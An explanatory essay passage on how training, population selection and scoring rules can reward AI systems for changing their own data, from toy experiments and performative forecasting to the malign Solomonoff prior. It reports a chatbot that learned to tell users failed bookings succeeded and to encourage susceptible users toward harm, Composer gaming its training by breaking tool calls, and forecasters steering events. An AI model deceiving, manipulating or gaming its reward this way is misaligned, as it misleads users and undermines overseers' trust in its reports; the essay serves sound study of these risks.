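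A short horizon helps only if designers train each action solely on the information it brings immediately. They also have to avoid choosing among finished agents by a month's results, which would favour any agent that happened to build the telescope, as with the rain forecasters and the second barometer. Such selection can also affect a supervised learner whose predictions change its data.

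## A supervised learner whose predictions change its data

A news site that predicts which articles its readers will click can become more accurate by learning more about them, or because the articles it shows change them. For example, if it keeps showing inflammatory stories, moderate readers may leave, and those who stay may be easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) named this kind of change auto-induced distributional shift, meaning a change in an algorithm's data caused by its own behaviour. Such a shift can be welcome. A good collision alarm leads to fewer collisions, which also changes the data it receives.

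Supervised learning, in which a program learns to match the answers it is given, normally assumes that the program's outputs don't change its data. If they do, it matters whether training favours programs that cause such changes. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for some behaviour "present" if the behaviour would improve the learner's score. The incentive is "revealed" if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would learn the behaviour more often than chance, and "hidden" if it wouldn't. A learner "pursues" the incentive if it behaves that way. For example, a program would score better on a test if it had memorised the answers, so an incentive to memorise them is present, but developers hide it by keeping the test out of the training data. A learner may fail to pursue a revealed incentive, perhaps because it's too hard to predict which stories drive readers away.

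### Two targets and a switch

Their simplest test resembles the earlier example in which a rain program could get a second barometer by outputting 0.5. At each step, a program with no inputs outputs predictions ŷ₁ and ŷ₂ of two random targets, y₁ and y₂. Both targets have mean 0, and y₂ always has variance 1. The variance of y₁ is normally σ², but it drops to zero if ŷ₂ was above 0.5 at the previous step.

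The expected squared error of a prediction c is the target's variance plus c². The best prediction for each target is therefore 0, which gives a total expected error of σ² + 1 per step. A program that always outputs 0 for y₁ and just over 0.5 for y₂ has an expected error of about 0 + 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. The false prediction adds about 0.25 to the error now and removes σ² from the error at the next step, so it lowers the average error whenever σ² is more than 0.25. If σ² is 1, the average error falls from 2 to about 1.25.

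Ordinary gradient descent doesn't find this strategy. After each step, it moves each prediction slightly towards the target that has just appeared. Since y₂ averages 0, these moves pull ŷ₂ back towards 0. The strategy reduces the error on y₁ one step later, but gradient descent uses that error to adjust only ŷ₁. The calculation leaves out the effect of the earlier ŷ₂ on that error, so the incentive exists but doesn't influence the updates.

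Population-based training adds an outer loop of selection around ordinary training. Developers use it to find good settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the predictions. It trains many learners in parallel. After every T steps, it replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20%, then randomly alters the settings. In this test, a learner's score was its error on the last of the T steps.

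The outer loop can select learners whose ŷ₂ is above 0.5 by chance. If each update moves ŷ₂ a fifth of the way to the latest target, this is the case about 7% of the time. A learner whose ŷ₂ was above 0.5 at the previous step has no variance in y₁, so it tends to score well, and the outer loop copies it along with its current value of ŷ₂. Gradient descent pulls the copies' ŷ₂ back towards 0, but frequent copying can outpace it. Luck on a single step can easily outweigh the advantage of having no variance in y₁, so the effect is more reliable in a large population.

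The results fit this explanation. All the learners had the same inner loss. Those trained by gradient descent alone almost never failed the test, but those in large populations with an outer loop often did. Failures became more common as populations grew and as copying became more frequent.

### Playing against one's own last move

The second test used reinforcement learning. An agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on its present choice and its previous one:

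| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting adds 0.5 to the present reward and subtracts 1 from the next one. An agent that always cooperates therefore averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers trained the agent only on its present reward, which should have made it defect. It failed the test if it cooperated more often than it defected.

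With an outer loop, agents often failed, even when T was 1 and the loop scored them on a single reward. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated one step ago, so it tends to get 0, while a habitual defector gets −0.5. Suppose one of five cooperating agents switches to defecting. It gets 0.5, the highest reward, so the outer loop copies it over another agent, which also gets 0.5 at the next step. After that, both defectors get −0.5 while the other three still get 0, and the loop starts replacing the defectors with copies of the cooperators. Five steps after the first defection, all five agents are cooperating again.

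Krueger and colleagues also tried an outer loop that maximised the total reward over T steps. It produced cooperation only when T was more than 1, so optimising reward over multiple steps can also reveal the incentive.

Another experiment had no outer loop. In Q-learning, a standard method, the agent keeps an average of the rewards that followed each action and usually takes the action with the higher average. If cooperation and defection were equally common as previous moves, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5. But an agent that mostly repeats its last move usually gets 0 when it cooperates, and often gets −0.5 when it defects because it also defected the move before. The two averages can end up almost equal, and the agent then keeps cooperating. As with the factory's motor log, the averages mix the effects of two variables that vary together, in this case the current move and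 the previous one. The agent mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs under starting conditions the researchers had specially chosen, and always learned to defect without them.

The researchers' remedy was context swapping. They ran several copies of the environment and moved every learner to a different copy after each step. If a learner makes a false prediction to remove the variance of y₁, another learner then gets the benefit. Since the outer loop compares learners with each other, the false prediction lowers the first learner's chance of being copied. The results of the two tests were:

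| Training method | Failures without swapping | Failures with swapping |
|---|---|---|
| Inner training alone | Almost none | Almost none |
| Population-based training | Frequent with large populations and short intervals | Near the level of inner training alone, but up to 20% cooperation with 10 learners and T = 1 |
| Outer loop maximising total reward (second test only) | Only when T was more than 1 | Greatly reduced |
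| Q-learning (second test only) | 10 of 30 runs | None |

### A simulated news site

The researchers then simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step, a reader arrives, and a small neural network predicts which article the reader will click and puts one at the top. Readers of that type then become more or less likely to return, depending on their interest in the top article, and their interest in that type of article grows. The network learned to predict clicks by gradient descent. In some runs, an outer loop also replaced the least accurate of 20 networks with copies of the most accurate every ten steps.

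Readers changed in every run because the researchers had built that into the simulation. After a few hundred steps, almost all readers were typically of one type. With the outer loop, accuracy rose faster, the mix of readers changed faster, and readers' interests changed more overall.

Faster learning could explain some of this, so the researchers also compared networks at the same accuracy. The networks in the outer loop had changed readers more than the others had when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below. This suggests that only fairly good predictors gained from the shift.

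Context swapping didn't noticeably reduce the shift in these runs, and without the outer loop it made the networks learn less well. The copies of the site became different over time, so a network that suited one copy's readers might not suit another's. Real sites also can't run on 20 separate copies of the public. They could divide their users into groups, but people in different groups talk to each other.

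### Language models trained on approval

Later simulations of recommender systems by Carroll and colleagues (2022) and Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) also found that training can favour influencing users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, looked for the same effect in chatbots. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and used other language models to simulate its users. In each round, the chatbot held conversations, the simulated users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and training made approved responses more likely.

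In one scenario, a user asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and disliked hearing about it, and the chatbot learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In another, users talked about temptations such as drugs or violence, and some approved when the chatbot encouraged them to give in. Even when only 2% of users approved of this, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice.

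Safety measures helped only partly. Adding ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the total, had little effect on the harmful behaviour but improved the chatbot's scores on tests for flattery and toxic language. When the researchers had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about bookings but began talking users out of them, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

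The chatbot was rewarded for the user's approval, and misleading the user was a quick way to get it. Unlike in the two-target test, this incentive was not hidden. In the scenario most like the news site, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience in the simulation, which could improve their later ratings, and the chatbot learned to leave out the risks.

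But the experiments involved no real users. In the main ones, conversations lasted only one or two turns and each started from a prepared scenario, so the chatbot couldn't gain by changing who came back the next day. Training on conversations of up to ten turns didn't make it significantly more harmful, though the researchers attribute this to unstable training. The experiments give stronger evidence that training can teach a chatbot to single out a few susceptible people than that training favours slow changes in a whole population.

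### Outer loops in real products

When a company retrains a model on data from its use, the model's outputs can affect its later training. Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrains its models on programmers' responses to them. In one report, Cursor describes a new version of Tab, a model that suggests edits, which made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers probably accepted about as many suggestions as before. The rate rose mainly because Tab made fewer suggestions that they would have rejected. Cursor wanted this result, but it also shows how a model's score can rise when its outputs change which cases are counted.

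Cursor's coding agent, Composer, is a clearer example. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a training cycle that can release a new version every five hours. At first, the training program discarded any example in which Composer called a tool incorrectly, and Composer started to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Failed attempts made similar attempts less likely, while discarded examples had no effect, so broken calls probably became relatively more likely. Training therefore favoured outputs that kept unfavourable examples out of the data. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

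Composer also began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward didn't penalise it for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues noticed that it was making fewer edits and changed the reward. Both problems arose in an agent trained by reinforcement learning, so they don't show that a supervised predictor would behave the same way. In the first case, training also pushed the agent to lose data rather than gather more.

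Choosing versions by live results is closer to population-based training. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at YouTube that does this. Gradient descent trains the model that ranks videos, while agents based on Google's Gemini models propose changes to its architecture, training method or reward. The agents test the most promising versions on viewers and use the results to choose further changes. People supply the initial idea and review the results. One new reward formula raised YouTube's site-wide metric by 0.05% and the metric for the part of the site under test by 0.17%. Wang and colleagues don't measure whether viewers' interests changed.

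Other companies have built similar loops for recommender systems. *A/B Agent* (2026) describes one that tests each round of strategies on 10% of real traffic. In *AgenticRecTune* (2026), the results of live tests inform the next proposals, but a person has to review each test before it starts.

YouTube's loop selects designs and retrains each one, whereas population-based training also copies what a learner has learned. If a ranking model happened to make its viewers more predictable, later models would therefore not inherit that tendency directly. But a reward formula that reliably made viewers more predictable could survive selection. If the same viewers stay with one version throughout a test, any change in their habits also counts toward that version's results. Reassigning viewers every day would work somewhat like context swapping.

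Automation also speeds up selection. Wang and colleagues estimate that people working in the usual way run one to ten experiments a week, while the agents run about a hundred. In the toy tests, more learners and more frequent selection both led to more failures.

Developers can also act as the outer loop by keeping the versions that users like. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which included a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The small group of users who tried the update liked it, and most offline evaluations looked good, but some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' response, then began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout because the model flattered people, reinforced their anger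 and encouraged impulsive decisions.

According to The Decoder, the update had become the favourite in testing because users returned more often. A company that selects models by how often users return directly favours those that change who its future users are. The episode shows that selecting by live results can lead a company to choose a harmful model despite the doubts of people who tested it by hand. But this was only one round of selection, and OpenAI thinks the new reward and other training changes had already made the model more agreeable.

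### Better predictions or easier people

Krueger and colleagues designed their tests to make any revealed incentive easy to pursue. A single number had to cross a threshold, the benefit came one step later, and there could be a thousand learners to choose from. A real recommender has a much smaller effect on each person, and a company usually compares far fewer versions using noisy results. The tests prove that training on present error alone can produce a program that doesn't ignore later effects, but they can't show how often this happens in real products.

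Companies could check whether a new model changes its users by extending their live tests. A company could give half its users the new model for a month while the other half keep the old one, then give everyone the old model. If the old model predicts the first group better than the second, the new model has probably made those users easier to predict. Neither Wang and colleagues nor OpenAI reports such a test. Without one, a rise in a live metric could come from a better model, from changed users or from both.

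In the two-target test, outputting more than 0.5 always made the prediction of y₂ worse, because it changed only the other target. But a published forecast can change the event it predicts, so a forecaster may be able to influence the world without becoming less accurate.

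## A forecaster whose published forecasts change events

Suppose the program that forecasts crowds at Saturday's outdoor market publishes a probability p every Friday, and the market is then crowded with probability 0.1 + 0.8p. Raising the forecast from 0 to 1 raises the chance of a crowd from 10% to 90%.

Only one forecast stays correct after people react to it. This fixed point is the solution of p = 0.1 + 0.8p, which is 0.5. Its expected squared error is 0.25, the same as for a 0.5 forecast of a fair coin toss.

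Every other forecast is wrong, yet has a lower expected error. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, split the expected squared error of a forecast p into two parts, where q is the event's true probability:

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first part comes from misreporting. The second is the uncertainty that remains even for a perfect forecaster. When forecasts can't affect events, the second part is constant, and a forecaster can only reduce its error by being honest. At the market, q depends on p, so the choice of forecast changes both parts:

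| Published forecast | True probability | Error from misreporting | Remaining uncertainty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.0025 | 0.21 | 0.2125 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.0025 | 0.21 | 0.2125 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The total expected error is 0.1 + 0.6p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5, the only honest forecast. A forecaster that minimises its expected error will therefore publish 0 or 1. Either forecast misreports the probability by ten percentage points and steers the market towards a more predictable result. The expected error is the same whether the forecast steers the market towards being full or empty.

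The benefit of steering depends on how much influence the forecasts have. If the forecaster publishes p, the true probability becomes 0.5 + α(p − 0.5), where α is 0.8 in the example. An extreme forecast then has an expected error of (1 − α)/2. If α is below 0.5, this is more than the 0.25 expected from an honest forecast, so honesty is better. If more people follow the forecasts and α rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the error of an extreme forecast falls from 0.10 to 0.05. A forecaster that minimises its error over many years would therefore benefit from gaining more influence, even though its only output is a number. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues) leaves open how much computation such a forecaster would use to increase its influence.

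*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced the general theory and the term. A prediction is performative if it influences what it predicts. For example, a bank that considers a customer likely to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A model is performatively stable if using it produces data on which no other model would do better. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss when each is judged on the data its own use would produce. At the market, a forecast of 0.5 is stable, while forecasts of 0 and 1 are optimal. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), neither property generally implies the other.

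Forecasts that people use don't always change events. In a thesis also called *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo Silva (2023) studied over a decade of data from a system that predicts which pupils in Wisconsin's public schools will fail to graduate on time. The predictions were accurate and schools consulted them, but Perdomo Silva found no evidence that they improved graduation rates.

### Refitting and optimising

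Whether the market program steers depends on how its developers train it. Suppose it publishes 0.6 for a long time, and the market is crowded on 58% of Saturdays. The developers refit the program to these records, and it then publishes 0.58. The next refit gives 0.564, and the one after that about 0.551. Each refit removes a fifth of the remaining distance to 0.5, the honest forecast, so the program converges on it.

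Refitting does this even though it makes the program's score worse. Each refit lowers the error on Saturdays already recorded but raises it on future ones. A program that starts by publishing 1 has an error of 0.10. After one refit, it publishes 0.9 and its error rises to 0.154. After a second, it publishes 0.82 and its error rises to about 0.189.

Training in small steps has the same result. At a forecast of 0.6, the true probability is 0.58. Lowering the forecast reduces the error if the calculation treats 0.58 as fixed, but raising it reduces the error if the calculation includes the crowd's response to the forecast. In this example, the two calculations give opposite directions for changing the forecast everywhere except at 0.5. Ordinary gradient descent uses the first calculation, as it did in the two-target test.

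Other training methods lead to steering. A program could try forecasts at random and record the average error for each. Forecasts of 0 and 1 would have an average error of 0.10 and a forecast of 0.5 would have 0.25, so the program would settle on 0 or 1. Oesterheld and colleagues also warn about searching for the training settings that give the best total score, which can favour steering in the same way as the outer loop in population-based training. Two programs with the same scoring formula and market can therefore end up publishing different forecasts, one 0.5 and the other 1, because they were trained differently.

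Perdomo and colleagues prove that refitting converges if the loss has a suitable shape and the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. With a sharper response, it can fail to converge, as in an example from Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2025). An intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. No forecast for these patients can be right, because a forecast above 70% lowers the risk to 20% and any other forecast leaves it at 90%. Gradient descent would keep moving the forecast back and forth across the threshold.

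A forecaster that optimised its accuracy would report exactly 70%. The patients would then get no extra care, and more of them would die. The forecaster's expected error would be 0.2² + 0.09 = 0.13, compared with about 0.41 for a forecast just above the threshold.

An honest forecast can also do harm. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper's program that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, where readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. The fixed points, where the published forecast matches the resulting probability of a run, are 10%, 60% and 90%. Refitting moves a forecast that starts a little below 60% down to 10%, and one that starts a little above 60% up to 90%. An arbitrary starting point can therefore make a bank run likely, even though nothing in the training favours one.

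Some researchers want to optimise a model's effects deliberately. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) develops methods for finding the performatively optimal model, because a stable one can have a much higher loss. This makes sense if the loss measures something people want to reduce, such as the cost of bad loans. If it measures only forecasting error, the same methods favour models that make the world more predictable, even if they don't improve it.

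### When the best-scoring forecast is honest

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this conflict can arise under every strictly proper scoring rule, not only squared error. For each rule, there is a case with a single fixed point where another forecast scores better. If the relation between forecast and event is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth relations, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, unless it is at an extreme such as 0 or 1.

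Misreporting is small when the forecast has little influence on the event. If the probability of a crowd were 0.42 + 0.3p, where p is the forecast, the fixed point would be 0.6. The best-scoring forecast would be 0.675, but the true probability would then be 0.6225. The forecaster would misreport by about five percentage points to reduce its expected squared error from 0.24 to 0.238. For squared error and yes-or-no events, the paper shows that the misreport is at most the strength of the influence times the forecast's distance from 0.5. Here the misreport equals that limit, 0.3 × 0.175 = 0.0525.

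But a small misreport can accompany a large effect on events. The paper's supplementary material describes a case in which the only fixed point is 0.8. For a forecast p below that point, the true probability is about 0.024 + 0.97p. A forecast of 0 therefore lowers the probability to 0.024, and the expected error is 0.024, compared with 0.16 at the fixed point. Anyone who compared the forecasts with what happened would find them wrong by only 2.4 percentage points and would have no sign that an honest forecaster could have published 0.8 and been exactly right.

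A different scoring rule can bring the best forecast close to a fixed point if the event has only two outcomes and the forecaster's influence has a known limit. One such rule gives a forecast of p a score of e^(Kp)(1/K + 1 − p) if the event happens and e^(Kp)(1/K − p) if it doesn't. With K = 100, the best forecast at the market is 0.54, and the true probability is then 0.532. The drawback is that the same small misreport lowers the expected score about 22,000 times as much when the true probability is 0.6 as when it is 0.5, so a program trained on this rule might become less accurate at lower probabilities. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule that brings the best forecast this close to a fixed point has the same kind of drawback, and that with three or more outcomes no proper scoring rule can bring the misreport arbitrarily close to zero.

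Boeken and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring only the first part of the squared error, (p − q)². At the market, this penalty is zero for a forecast of 0.5 and 0.01 for a forecast of 0 or 1, so the forecaster does best by publishing 0.5, which matches the probability it produces. Although q is unknown, two independent outcomes under the same forecast give an estimate of the penalty that is right on average. The estimate is (1 − p)² if both markets are crowded, p² if neither is, and p² − p if only one is. The method could work for a chain of similar markets, but not for a single election, which has only one outcome.

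Audits are another possibility. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds them to a model of forecasting and constructs a simple class of scoring rules that discourage manipulation.

### The Predict-O-Matic

*The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a 2019 story by the researcher Abram Demski, explores this problem. A company is building a machine that predicts everything, and expects everyone to use it. An intern worries that the machine can't be a passive observer, because people will act on its predictions, and that it could become more accurate by making self-fulfilling prophecies. An engineer replies that training only moves each prediction towards what happened, without accounting for the effects of the prediction.

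The reply is incomplete because training corrects only predictions that turn out wrong. It leaves correct predictions alone, whatever made them correct, so it will preserve any self-fulfilling prophecy the machine happens to make. The story also compares parts of the machine to traders in a prediction market, who can profit by making their own bets come true.

One response was that the machine might have no special model of itself. It might represent a box called the Predict-O-Matic like any other object, without identifying the box's outputs as its own. Nothing would then lead it to search for a prediction that makes itself true. The market program suggests that this is only partly right. A program that doesn't model how its forecasts affect crowds can't work out that publishing 1 would reduce its error to 0.10. But the refitted program doesn't model that effect either, and it still ends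 up at the fixed point.

*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, by a proponent of that response, describes three other ways for a predictor to reach a fixed point without recognising itself. In the first, the program believes that some predictor, perhaps another machine, is always right. It drafts a story about the future in which that predictor publishes 0.9, and calculates that the chance of a crowd would then be 0.82. This contradicts its belief, so it changes the forecast in the story to 0.82, which makes the chance 0.756, and it keeps adjusting until the forecast and the chance agree at 0.5.

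In the second way, a program may simulate a forecaster that is simulating another forecaster, and so on, until the innermost one runs out of computing power and publishes nothing. If the market is crowded 30% of the time without a forecast, the forecaster simulating the innermost one predicts 0.3. The next one out predicts 0.34 and the one after that 0.372, with each layer coming closer to 0.5.

In the third way, people simply ask the program the same question repeatedly, and each time it accounts for how they will react to its last answer. Its answers then follow the same path as repeated refitting. The post's author conceded in the comments that the first process wouldn't always reach a fixed point, but argued that a good search for plausible stories would tend to find one.

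Much of the wider disagreement arose because people imagined different kinds of training. Those who thought a predictor without a self-model would be safe mostly had in mind a program trained on a fixed archive. Their critics imagined one that makes forecasts in the real world and is scored on what happens. If such a program changes at random and keeps the changes that lower its error, it can learn to influence events through its forecasts without any concept of itself.

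The critics also argued that training favours simple models. If a model has to predict its own behaviour, reusing its prediction machinery is simpler than learning a second copy, and this could lead it to identify with the predictor in its world model. The reply was that training data usually contain nothing about the model, so it doesn't need to predict itself. This reply is weaker if developers add the model's published forecasts, and the events that followed, to the training data.

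### Answers that nobody reads

Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke propose the counterfactual oracle in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*. It is the system mentioned earlier that is scored only on answers nobody reads. A random event determines which answers stay hidden.

At the market, a program scored in this way can't gain by publishing 0 or 1, because its forecast affects the crowd only on Saturdays that don't count towards its score. If the chance of a crowd is 0.3 when no forecast is published, the program's best answer is 0.3. This works even for an oracle that searches for the highest possible score and understands its own influence perfectly.

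The first drawback is that the forecast describes a world in which nobody reads it. If it gives a 0.3 chance of a crowd, that chance rises to 0.34 once stallholders see it. This is less of a problem for warnings. The oracle would report a 90% risk of death for the patients in intensive care, which doctors need to know before they decide to treat them.

Scoring is also slow, since a service that hides one in a hundred of its weekly market forecasts gets a score only about every two years. In the hospital, hiding forecasts would leave a few patients without the care that those forecasts would have triggered. When a forecast is hidden, people must also behave as they would if the oracle had never made one. If a rival newspaper publishes its own forecast, the oracle's hidden forecast has to account for the effect of the published one.

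*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* suggests that, instead of hiding forecasts at random, users ask what would happen if they ignored the answer. It adds that the question should perhaps specify that people ignore all other powerful predictors too. Users then don't have to wait for days when nobody reads the forecast, but they lose the scoring that made an accurate answer the best one.

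### A forecast for each decision

Users can ask what would happen under each of their options instead of what will happen. Boeken and colleagues give the example of a health agency forecasting infections. If a forecast of many cases leads to social distancing, which prevents them, and a forecast of few cases leads to no action and many cases, then no single forecast is right. But one forecast for infections with social distancing and another for infections without it can both be right. This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the decision, and if nothing else influences both the decision and the outcome.

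The forecaster can still influence the decision. Suppose the town council can hold the market in the square, where the chance of a crowd is 0.5, or in the park, where it is 0.25. The council wants a crowd and always chooses the place with the higher forecast. If the forecaster reports the true chances, the council chooses the square, and the forecaster's expected squared error is 0.25. If it reports 0.2 for the square and 0.25 for the park, the council chooses the park, and the expected error falls to about 0.19. Nobody discovers that the forecast for the square was false, because the market isn't held there.

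These probabilities come from an example by Othman and Sandholm. They proved in 2010 that if a decision-maker always takes the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee both honest forecasts about the chosen option and the choice of the best option. In the hospital, a forecaster could truthfully put the risk at 90% without extra care and falsely put it even higher with extra care. The doctors would then withhold the extra care, and the forecaster's expected error would be 0.09 instead of 0.16.

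One of two well-known ways around this result is for the council to sometimes choose at random and give more weight to scores from places it rarely chooses. If it uses the park 1% of the time, it multiplies the scores from those days by 100. The forecaster then gains nothing by influencing the choice, but the council has to be willing to choose every option occasionally, including terrible ones.

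The council could instead reward the forecaster according to how much the council likes the result. Boeken and colleagues show that adding a bonus for accuracy then makes honesty about the chosen option strictly best for the forecaster, as long as the bonus is too small to make a worse option attractive. This requires the council to state exactly what it values. It also rewards the forecaster for crowded markets, which gives it a reason to bring them about by any other means it has.

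### Forecasters in competition

Hudson keeps the simple decision rule but scores at least two forecasters against each other. With two forecasters, each one's score is its own accuracy minus the other's. If a change of location makes the crowd easier to predict, both become more accurate by the same amount, so their scores don't change.

Suppose two forecasters both know the true probabilities, and a council goes by the higher of their two forecasts for each place. If both report 0.2 for the square and 0.25 for the park, the council chooses the park and both score zero. But either could do better by reporting the true probability for the square, 0.5. The council would then choose the square, where the honest forecaster's error is 0.25 and the other's is 0.34, so the honest one wins by 0.09. Overstating a bad option also fails, because the council would choose it and the exaggeration would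 count against the forecaster who made it.

Hudson proves that honest forecasting by everyone is always an equilibrium, so no forecaster can gain by changing its report alone. In every equilibrium, the decision-maker takes the best option. With a suitable procedure, the number of comparisons needed to find that option grows with the logarithm of the number of options, so a thousand options take about ten comparisons. Among scoring rules that treat outcomes alike, only this kind of competition gives the guarantee. Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident.

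For the original market forecast, the same subtraction would also remove the benefit of steering. If one forecaster says 0.5, another says 1, and people act on the average of 0.75, the true probability is 0.7. The expected squared errors are then 0.25 and 0.30, so the forecaster who says 0.5 scores better. Under this scoring, each forecaster does best by publishing 0.5, whatever its rival publishes.

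Hudson tested the idea with small neural networks in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. A simulated user chose among the actions mostly according to the predictions. The training calculation deliberately included the effect of each prediction on the user's choice, so it encouraged steering. Without competitive scoring, the networks became very accurate about the actions the user chose, but their accuracy across all actions rose and then dropped sharply, and the user's results stopped improving. With competitive scoring, both kinds of accuracy increased, and the user's results kept improving.

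A second experiment started with a network that had already learned to steer. One remedy removed the effect of predictions on the user's choice from the training calculation, which is similar to training on historical records. Scoring the network against an identical copy of itself worked about as well. Scoring it against a slightly different version, made by randomly switching off parts of the network, removed the steering faster and more completely. The experiments show that the method can work, but they used tiny networks and simulated users, so it may not work with a large model and real people.

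The main theorems assume that the forecasters have the same information. If one has none and reports 0.5 for both places, its error is 0.25 wherever the market is held. The better-informed forecaster then again has a reason to steer the council's choice. If the council uses the average of the two forecasts, the informed forecaster can send the market to the park by reporting 0 for the square, and it wins by 0.0625 instead of drawing. Two copies of one model would have the same information, but they might also cooperate.

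Competition also works only if the forecasters have no way to influence events except by publishing forecasts. A forecaster that could secretly book a popular band for the park would have information its rival lacked, and would win by predicting the crowd the band attracted.

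## An ideal predictor whose hypotheses contain agents

The market forecasters could gain from steering because something scored their forecasts against later events. Solomonoff induction is a formula for prediction that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. No machine can run it exactly, but theorists use it as a standard for how well a predictor could do. It involves no training or scoring, so nothing selects its predictions for their effects. Some researchers argue that agents could still end up controlling its predictions, because some of its hypotheses would contain agents.

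### Averaging over every program

The data arrive as a string of bits, such as 1 for each rainy day and 0 for each dry one. Every program whose output begins with the data so far counts as a hypothesis about where they came from. A program that is ℓ bits long has a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves its weight. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) writes the total weight behind a string x as

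M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

where the sum runs over all programs p whose output starts with x. The probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x), the share of the remaining weight that belongs to programs that output a 1 next.

Suppose the data are 0101, and only two programs fit. One is 10 bits long and repeats 01 forever. The other is 14 bits long and prints 0101 followed by endless 1s. The first has 16 times the weight of the second, so the probability that the next bit is 0 is 16/17, or about 94%. A program that gets even one bit wrong has zero weight, however short it is, so a 0 would eliminate the second program. If two programs fit the data equally well and one is 20 bits shorter, the shorter one has about a million times the weight.

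The formula also works for random events if some hypotheses give probabilities. Suppose the weather follows a rule μ that takes K bits to write down. Since μ is one of the hypotheses, the average can't give the data less than 2^(−K) times the probability that μ gives them:

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K) μ(x), and therefore −log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) + K

The second inequality compares total surprise in bits. If K is 1,000, the predictor's total surprise is at most 1,000 bits more than that of someone who knew the rule from the start, however many days go by. Sterkenburg proves in *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) that a bound of this kind holds on every sequence. Squared error has a similar limit. With the same K, the bound in *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) implies that the squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities would add up to at most about 347 on average over the whole future.

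The proof doesn't depend on who chose the data or why, so the guarantee holds even if the predictor runs no experiments and has no influence over the data. The hardness results for passive learners don't apply, because the formula ignores how much computation it requires. But the guarantee covers only data the predictor receives. If nobody ever heats the factory's motor, two programs that disagree only about the effect of heating keep the same relative weights.

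Real programs can't match this guarantee. Sterkenburg explains why with an argument adapted from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of 50% or less. A program can generate this sequence by running the predictor, yet the predictor's surprise is at least 1 bit at every step, so its total surprise grows without limit. Solomonoff induction avoids this problem only because no computer can calculate it exactly. Sterkenburg also questions whether Solomonoff induction is universal, since the world might not follow a computable rule.

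### Programs with inhabitants

In a 2016 blog post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that these starting weights, known as the Solomonoff prior or universal prior, are "malign". He meant that agents with their own aims could control predictions based on the weights. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) sets out the argument step by step.

The first premise is that some short programs describe universes with intelligent inhabitants. The weights depend on a program's length, not its running time, so a tiny program can run a vast universe for billions of years without losing weight. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on. Xu estimates 6 bytes or less for the rules, 8 for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and 2 for choosing which cell to read as output. The total is about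 16 bytes, though Xu gives 10 to 1,000 as a reasonable range. The 8 bytes for the starting pattern are a guess, because nobody has found a pattern that leads to life.

The second premise is that some of these inhabitants would want to influence other universes, perhaps to gain resources there. If they discovered that their laws of physics were simple, they could infer that their universe had a large weight in the prior. They could then affect predictions by changing whatever part of their universe the program reads. For example, one very long program simulates our universe, checks every hour whether there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon, and outputs a 1 if there is. People could change that program's output by moving iron to or from the Moon.

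According to the third premise, the inhabitants would look for people who use the prior to make important decisions, and make their universe's output match those people's data. Their program would then keep its weight while programs that didn't match the data lost theirs. When a decision they cared about came up, the inhabitants would output whatever was most likely to produce the result they wanted.

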